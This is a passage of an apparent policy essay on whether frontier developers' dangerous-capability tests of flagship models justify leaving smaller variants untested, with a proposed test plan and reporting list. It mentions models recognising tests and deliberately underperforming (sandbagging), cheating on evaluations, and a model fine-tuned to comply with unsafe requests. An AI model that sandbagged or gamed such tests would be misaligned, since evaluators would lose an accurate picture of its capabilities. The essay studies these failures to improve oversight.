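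Google also concluded that 3.7 Flash fell short of the tracked capability level for these weapons, a lower threshold it introduced in April for significant risks that may appear earlier. A model can set off the alert for the higher level without reaching the lower one because alerts are meant to go off early and because, as Google acknowledges, its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

The model did not reach any alert threshold for manipulation or AI research. It could complete individual coding tasks but couldn't combine them into a whole research project without human help. Google released it with updated safeguards against misuse for weapons and hacking.

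The weapons alert is the best example in Google's record of what a direct test can add. The cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash mention an earlier alert only for hacking, which is also the only area in which Google reported extra tests of those models. Those tests could not have revealed a change in biology or chemistry ability, so it is unclear whether 3.6 Flash would have reached the weapons alert too.

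For 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind went back to relying on another model's results, this time those of another Flash model. It found no material increase over 3.7 Flash in the relevant areas and concluded that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach any tracked or critical level. This comparison is easier to defend than one with an older Pro model, because 3.7 Flash is closely related and from the month before. However, 3.7 Flash had reached two alert thresholds, and the 3.8 card, unlike those for 3.5 and 3.6, mentions no extra testing in either area.

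### Gemini 4

Google began the Gemini 4 family with a full assessment of one model, Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It includes testing by outside groups, and its weapons section addresses whether Argon recognised tests and deliberately underperformed.

Three more models followed within weeks, and they don't form a neat order from large to small. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on November 12, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as the fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. It is adapted from the more powerful Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Fernandez, 2026). Google could make the same argument for a model like this that it made for Gemini 3 Flash.

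That argument doesn't fit Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released six days later. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Neon one point ahead of Carbon on a general index of ability and reports that it costs about 17% less per task. A one-point lead on a general index is weak evidence about hacking or biology, but it means Google couldn't excuse Neon from testing just because it is cheaper. Google would have to show that Neon brought no material increase in the areas the framework covers.

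The names and prices in this family therefore don't reliably show which models Google tested. A reader who sees a surprising score from one of these models can check the frontier safety section of its model card, which in the Gemini 3 series identified the model Google had assessed. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists separate cards even for the Flash-Lite models, the company's cheapest line.

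### OpenAI's case-by-case approach

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers any release, regardless of model size, that has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't already address. Its examples include distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. In practice, OpenAI has to do at least some testing to notice that a small model is unexpectedly capable.

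OpenAI has applied the idea in different ways. Fortune reports that in 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". A few months later, the company tested gpt-5-thinking-mini in its cyber range, and it later ran many of its own tests on the smaller GPT-5.6 models. In both families, outside testers evaluated only the flagships.

The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the fullest account of how OpenAI treats a lesser model. Instant models reason little before they answer. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 Instant has fewer parameters than GPT-5.5 Thinking, so it may not strictly be a smaller variant, but the question of how to treat a lesser model still applies. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in both cybersecurity and biology.

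For the hacking tests, OpenAI ran Instant at its "xhigh" reasoning effort, although users get it at low effort. Even at that setting, Instant did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three tests. The cyber range results were:

| Model | Scenarios passed, of 13 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 9 |

OpenAI treated Instant as High because it closely matched GPT-5.4 Thinking, an older model that the company had already put at that level. The relevant comparison was therefore with the weakest model known to need the safeguards. Instant was less capable than the new flagship, GPT-5.5 Thinking, but that didn't show whether Instant was High.

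(One result is a reminder of how noisy these tests are. Instant failed the basic version of a scenario about keeping control of a hacked machine, and passed the longer, expanded version.)

In biology, OpenAI applied the High safeguards to Instant although its scores were mixed, which shows that a developer can give a smaller model the flagship's safeguards without conclusive test results. Instant scored above the typical expert on virology questions and just above 80% on the tacit-knowledge test when refusals counted as correct. But it scored below the expert baseline on ProtocolQA, and below both the indicative threshold and the models OpenAI compared it with on TroubleshootingBench.

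OpenAI ran none of its AI research tests on Instant. It considered the model to be below High because Instant is less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking "across several intelligence evaluations". In the same release, OpenAI tested Instant directly in two other areas. It relied on the stronger model only for AI research, where the margin of safety was wider because OpenAI saw no plausible chance that Instant would reach High.

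### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic has given models in the same family different safeguards after testing them. It released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standard and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 under the less strict Level 2, and says the testing informed both decisions. In October 2025, it released Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its range, under Level 2 after tests indicated that the model posed only limited risks in weapons development. The larger Sonnet 4.5 was under Level 3.

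Test accuracy matters more when a developer chooses safeguards separately for each model. If OpenAI treats a whole model family as High and overlooks a reversal within it, the smaller model still has the stronger safeguards, whereas Haiku would have been released with weaker ones if Anthropic had underestimated it.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to these releases required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. That meant either a fourfold increase in effective computation (a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power) or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. A smaller variant released alongside its flagship would seldom meet the first condition, though one released later might meet the second. Anthropic rewrote the policy in early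 2026, so these triggers explain its 2025 decisions but can't be assumed to match its current rules.

xAI tested its cheaper model directly. Grok 4 Fast is a faster, less expensive counterpart to Grok 4, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives its scores with the safeguards removed:

| Test | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|
| BioLP-Bench (laboratory protocols) | 39.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 54.5% |
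| WMDP, biology (hazardous knowledge) | 85.2% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 77.5% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 81.4% |
| CyBench (40 capture-the-flag challenges) | 30.0% |
| MakeMeSay (manipulating another AI model into using a codeword) | 12% |

xAI concludes that Fast "approaches but remains below" the dangerous capabilities of Grok 4. The card has no column for Grok 4, however, so a reader must find the flagship's scores elsewhere to check whether it led on every test or only overall. A reversal on one of the seven would be compatible with xAI's conclusion.

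Even xAI relied partly on the flagship, leaving its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks unchanged from Grok 4. It also reported scores for Fast only with reasoning switched on, although customers can run the model without it. This is a reasonable way to limit testing, since the model is presumably more capable when it reasons. xAI tested Fast in much the same areas as a later flagship, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

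### The European Union

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most specific rule on when one model's results can stand in for another's. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed all of it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this rule.

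Under the code, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three things are true:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
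- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's design, capabilities or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk.

The reference model must have been through the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison. Under the code, this second condition is automatically met when both models are the developer's own.

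The exemption mainly frees the developer from having to bring in independent evaluators. The developer must still assess the smaller model's risks, and it needs to run some benchmarks on both models to compare them.

The developer also has to make the case separately for each risk, so a reversal in one area needn't affect the others. With hints, for example, gpt-5-thinking-mini solved twice as many cyber range scenarios as the flagship, so OpenAI could hardly have called it similarly safe in hacking. The cyber range may be too elaborate to count as a lightweight benchmark, but OpenAI would still have known that the two models differed in capability. But it could have claimed the exemption for biology if mini's biology scores were no higher than the flagship's.

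A smaller model may also be outside these rules altogether. They apply to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has it if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Training one with 100 billion parameters on the same data would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, just above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

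Distillation makes a model's training compute harder to count. The AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the compute a teacher model uses to generate answers for its student adds to the student's total. The much larger amount used to train the teacher doesn't obviously count. A distilled model could therefore gain a good deal of a flagship's skill and still fall below the compute threshold.

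A smaller variant's obligations also depend on how the developer made it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer's later work on a pre-trained model is part of that model's life cycle, so a fine-tuned version of a flagship keeps the flagship's obligations. A smaller variant with its own pre-training run would presumably be a separate model, with its training computation counted separately. Another company that modifies the flagship generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

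### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. The 100-billion-parameter model in the example above would need to train on more than eight times as much text to reach it. The total includes the computation used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. The flagship's computation would therefore count toward the total for a smaller variant adapted directly from it. The definition doesn't mention distillation, so only a student model's own computation would probably count if it were trained from scratch, and many such models would be exempt.

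For models above the threshold, SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the law doesn't prescribe which tests to run. It doesn't forbid a developer from relying on a flagship's results if its framework allows this, as Google's does. But a developer that skipped an assessment its framework required would break the law as well as its own policy.

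The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computation to train. It also covered any model distilled from one of these, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The developer of such a distilled model would have needed a written safety protocol with testing procedures, however few operations the model's own training took.

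Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The distillation clause in the June text may therefore no longer apply, and a developer would need to check the amended definition of a frontier model.

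## Deciding which models to test

A developer that tests only its flagship is drawing a conclusion about models it hasn't tested. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. The argument for then leaving Sonnet and Haiku largely untested has four premises:

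1. The flagship is the most capable model in the family overall.
2. Models that are less capable overall are also less capable at dangerous tasks.
3. The tests brought out the flagship's full ability.
4. The flagship scored below the capability threshold.

If all four are true, every smaller variant is below the threshold too.

### How each cause of a reversal affects the argument

When a smaller or cheaper model outscores a flagship because of a real difference in skill, overall capability is not a reliable guide to dangerous capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry guide from the Frontier Model Forum, warns that two models can do about equally well on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow field that matters for risk. Gemini 3.6 Flash's lead over 3.1 Pro on general benchmarks suggests that newer training may even make a cheaper model the most capable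 in its family.

Refusals, sandbagging, cheating that earns no credit and runs that end early all hide some of the flagship's ability from testers. This is the most serious failure because the flagship may be over the threshold even though it scored lower. A smaller variant's higher score on the same test can be the first sign of the problem, so it makes sense to test smaller variants even if nobody is worried about them. Flagships may be especially prone to the problem. Dombrowski and colleagues found that safeguards generally hid more capability in larger models, though they studied only two model families and would want to see more before generalising.

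Outsiders can rarely check how hard a developer tried to bring out a model's full ability. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, compared what seven developers had disclosed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI reported testing a helpful-only model, and neither reported training a model specifically for the dangerous tasks. Three of the other five reported no tests.

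A flagship can score below the threshold by chance. If the threshold is 50%, a flagship with a true success rate of 52% will often score under it. If a smaller model outscores the flagship only by chance, the argument may still be sound, but the test may be too noisy to show which side of the threshold either model is on.

A cheaper model can be the better choice for an attacker without being more capable. This is consistent with all four premises, so the developer has to consider cost separately.

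### What testing only the flagship saves

Thorough testing takes a lot of expert time. Automated benchmarks are fairly quick to run, but they often give an incomplete picture. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attacks by expert testers and trials with human participants take longer and can provide stronger evidence. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for a team to prepare, run and analyse most evaluations. At 20 days each, one team assessing two smaller variants in four risk areas, one after another, would need 160 business days, or more than seven months. The team could reuse its test designs and do some of the work in parallel, but developers now sometimes release several models within weeks of each other.

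Developers also have some reason to focus their testing on the flagship. Most of the recorded reversals are small, and only one is probably more than chance. That one involved gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI still judged to be below its High level in cybersecurity. Experts who spend weeks on a weaker model have less time for the flagship, where a dangerous capability is more likely to appear first. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models behind the frontier usually need only a comparison with a model that has already been tested.

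But OpenAI knew that mini was below the High threshold because it had tested mini. It would have expected the family to solve at most two of the five cyber range scenarios with hints based on the flagship's results alone, but mini solved four. The difference didn't change OpenAI's decision in August 2025 because both models were well short of the threshold. A much smaller difference could matter for a family close to a threshold.

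Smaller variants also tend to reach more people. When GPT-5 users hit their usage limits, OpenAI switched them to mini versions of the models. If a widely used model turns out to be over the threshold, more people could misuse it.

Open-weight models leave even less room for error, because the developer can't take them back. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with nearly all unsafe requests while maintaining its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA.

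### How far below the threshold is far enough

The Frontier Model Forum suggests judging a comparison by how close the models are to a threshold. Far below it, even a large measurement error wouldn't matter. Close to it, a small rise on a benchmark could reflect meaningful progress towards a dangerous capability. One way to make this precise is to rely on the flagship's result only if

threshold − flagship's score > plausible excess + sampling error

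where the plausible excess is the most by which a smaller variant is likely to beat the flagship.

Suppose the threshold is 50%, and the flagship attempts each of 200 tasks ten times. Among the recorded reversals on tests that report an average score, the largest lead is o4-mini's six points on PaperBench, so six points is a reasonable starting value for the excess. Two standard errors are a reasonable allowance for sampling error. With Miller's example variances, the standard error is

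√((1/12 + 1/6 ÷ 10) / 200) = √(0.1 / 200) ≈ 2.2 points

The allowance is therefore about 4.5 points, and the flagship needs to score at least 10.5 points below the threshold. If it scores 38%, it is 12 points below, and the developer can rely on its result. If it scores 46%, it is only four points below, which is less than o4-mini's lead on PaperBench even before allowing for sampling error, so the developer needs to test the smaller variants.

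| Flagship's score | Distance from the threshold | Distance needed with 200 tasks | Distance needed with 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 12 points | 10.5 points: flagship is enough | 14 points: test the smaller variants |
| 46% | 4 points | 10.5 points: test the smaller variants | 14 points: test the smaller variants |

A flagship score of 38% is therefore low enough only if the test has at least 112 tasks, so it is low enough on a 200-task test but not on a 60-task one.

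A smaller model's lead can exceed six points. On the cyber range with hints, gpt-5-thinking-mini led by two scenarios out of five, or 40 points. With a lead that large and only five scenarios, the required distance below the threshold is about 67 points, which no flagship can meet when the threshold is 50%. A developer that uses such a small test should run every variant on it.

However, o4-mini's lead on PaperBench may be partly luck, in which case the calculation counts some of the noise twice. This errs on the side of caution, which is reasonable because missing a dangerous capability can do far more harm than running an unnecessary test.

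The calculation also assumes that the threshold is fixed and the model's ability is fully measured. Prompts and tools often improve within months of a release, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving a buffer for later gains. Some developers set an alert threshold early enough to include one. If the 50% threshold has no buffer and the developer expects later techniques to add five points, a flagship that scores 38% is too close to the threshold, even with 200 tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute believes experiments with different elicitation methods could be a cheap way to forecast gains from later techniques.

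Many thresholds have no published score, but the developer can still check whether the flagship has reached an alert threshold. If it has, there is little margin left to justify skipping tests on a smaller model. Gemini 3 Pro had already reached Google's alert threshold for hacking, so by this rule Google should have tested Gemini 3 Flash for hacking as well.

OpenAI had to make a similar choice with its open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b to maximise its dangerous capabilities, because it was more capable than gpt-oss-20b. In hacking, even the fine-tuned model was far below OpenAI's High capability threshold, and it solved no cyber range scenario without hints. The margin was smaller in biology. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, which was below High, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, but OpenAI had recently started treating another model,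 ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. The 20b model's weaker factual knowledge makes it unlikely to be better at biology than the larger one, but testing it directly would have provided stronger evidence.

### A test plan for a model family

The developer should begin with cheap automated tests of every model it plans to release, including any setting that gives a model more computation. OpenAI didn't rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, which gives gpt-5-thinking extra parallel computation, because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results "strong proxies". That assumption is reasonable for a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but the extra computation could raise a model's score on a hacking test.

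In its guidelines for measuring a model's full capabilities, METR (2024) recommends using the highest-scoring version of the model. Evaluators can run several versions to find it, or choose a few and explain why they expect those to do best, for example because they score higher on a relevant benchmark. By the same reasoning, flagship status alone doesn't justify testing only the flagship in a model family.

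All models need the same tools, prompts and limits, and the limits should be generous enough for the flagship. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a single improvement, such as training a model to use tools, can raise its score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model. A smaller variant could therefore beat its flagship just because it has a better harness.

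The tests should also be hard enough to show differences between the models, which rules out saturated tests such as OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test. To save money, the developer can start with part of a large benchmark and run the rest only if a model comes close to a level of concern. Long hacking tests are also affordable, since repeating GPT-5's unaided cyber range runs would cost about $1,500 per extra model at AISI's prices.

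If a smaller variant scores higher than the flagship, the next step is to check whether the gap comes from chance, then refusals, then differences in run length. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is easy to fix and has little to do with the model's underlying ability. Its examples include ethical refusals, giving up with plenty of tokens left, and submitting an answer without checking it. The evaluator can fix the problem and run the task again, or count the run as a success. Failures of reasoning or knowledge count against the model if they remain after a serious attempt to fix them.

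Both models need the same corrections, because uneven ones could create or hide a reversal. METR also warns evaluators against choosing which runs to exclude or repeat in a way that lowers the total score. A significant drop in the score after such changes is evidence of gaming. METR based this advice on experience but had not yet run a full evaluation this way, so the categories may be harder to apply than they sound.

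The checks can also change the decision about the flagship. If the flagship scored lower because it refused or stopped early, the developer should compare its corrected score with the threshold.

Any variant near the threshold then needs full expert testing, whether or not it beat the flagship. The developer now has the variant's own score, so it no longer has to guess how far the variant might exceed the flagship. In the 200-task example, a variant that scores 41% could plausibly have a true score as high as 45.5%, which is still below the 50% threshold. One that scores 47% could have a true score as high as 51.5%, so experts should examine it.

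The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of expert test. One examines a particular obstacle to causing harm, for example by checking whether a novice can follow a laboratory procedure with the model's help. The other simulates a large part of an attack and measures how much more often people succeed with the model than without it.

A developer that doesn't want to pay for this could give the smaller variant the flagship's safeguards, as long as it checks that they work. GPT-6 Sol, for example, resisted fewer cyber jailbreaks than Astra. These safeguards do little for an open-weight model because other people can remove them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* therefore recommends testing a reasonable range of changes that a malicious user could make, including fine-tuning.

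The developer should test a model again after specialising it, since training for security or biology could raise its score in the area of concern. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, proposes a checklist that includes safety tests after distillation or preference tuning (training on people's choices between answers) and a comparison with the original model.

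New evidence about the flagship can also make a retest necessary. Suppose a developer exempts a smaller variant because it believes the flagship is safe, then finds that the flagship is more dangerous than it thought. Under the *Code of Practice*, the developer has six months to find another suitable model for the comparison or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. Six months is a long time for a model already in wide use, so running the cheap automated tests straight away would be safer.

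### What to disclose

STREAM is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits, and think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking and AI research. Under the standard, a developer should identify the exact version of the model it tested. If it released a different version, it should estimate the difference in capability, though it may describe the difference briefly in words.

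A smaller variant that relies on its flagship's results needs at least as much explanation. Calling it "less capable" isn't enough, because the reader needs to know on which tests and by how much. For each model in the family, a report should give:

- the risk areas in which the developer tested the model directly, and those in which it relied on another model
- the exact version, its reasoning setting and the safeguards that were active
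- the tools, prompts and limits on turns, tokens and time
- the number of tasks, runs and successes, with confidence intervals and the threshold
- the number of refusals, and scores with those runs counted as failures, left out and counted as successes
- the length of the runs and how many ended because the model stopped or reached a limit

STREAM already covers much of this, including refusals, limits, the number of runs and measures of uncertainty. Reporting run lengths as well would have let readers check OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-5 reversal. Results for each task would help too.

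The report should also state whether both models took the same form of the test. *EvalCards* (2025) proposes a general format for reporting evaluations, which includes whether a test used images or only text. The form of the test can matter as much as the choice of model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% on the full version and 46.0% on the text-only version. If a smaller variant scored 44% on the text-only version, it would appear to beat the flagship when compared with the flagship's full-test score, even though the flagship scored higher on the same questions.

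Developers may have good reason to withhold some details, such as dangerous answers or ways around safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

METR also proposes that evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would then try to do so. If a developer plans to use the flagship's result to exempt its smaller variants from testing, that team should make its attempt before the developer releases them.
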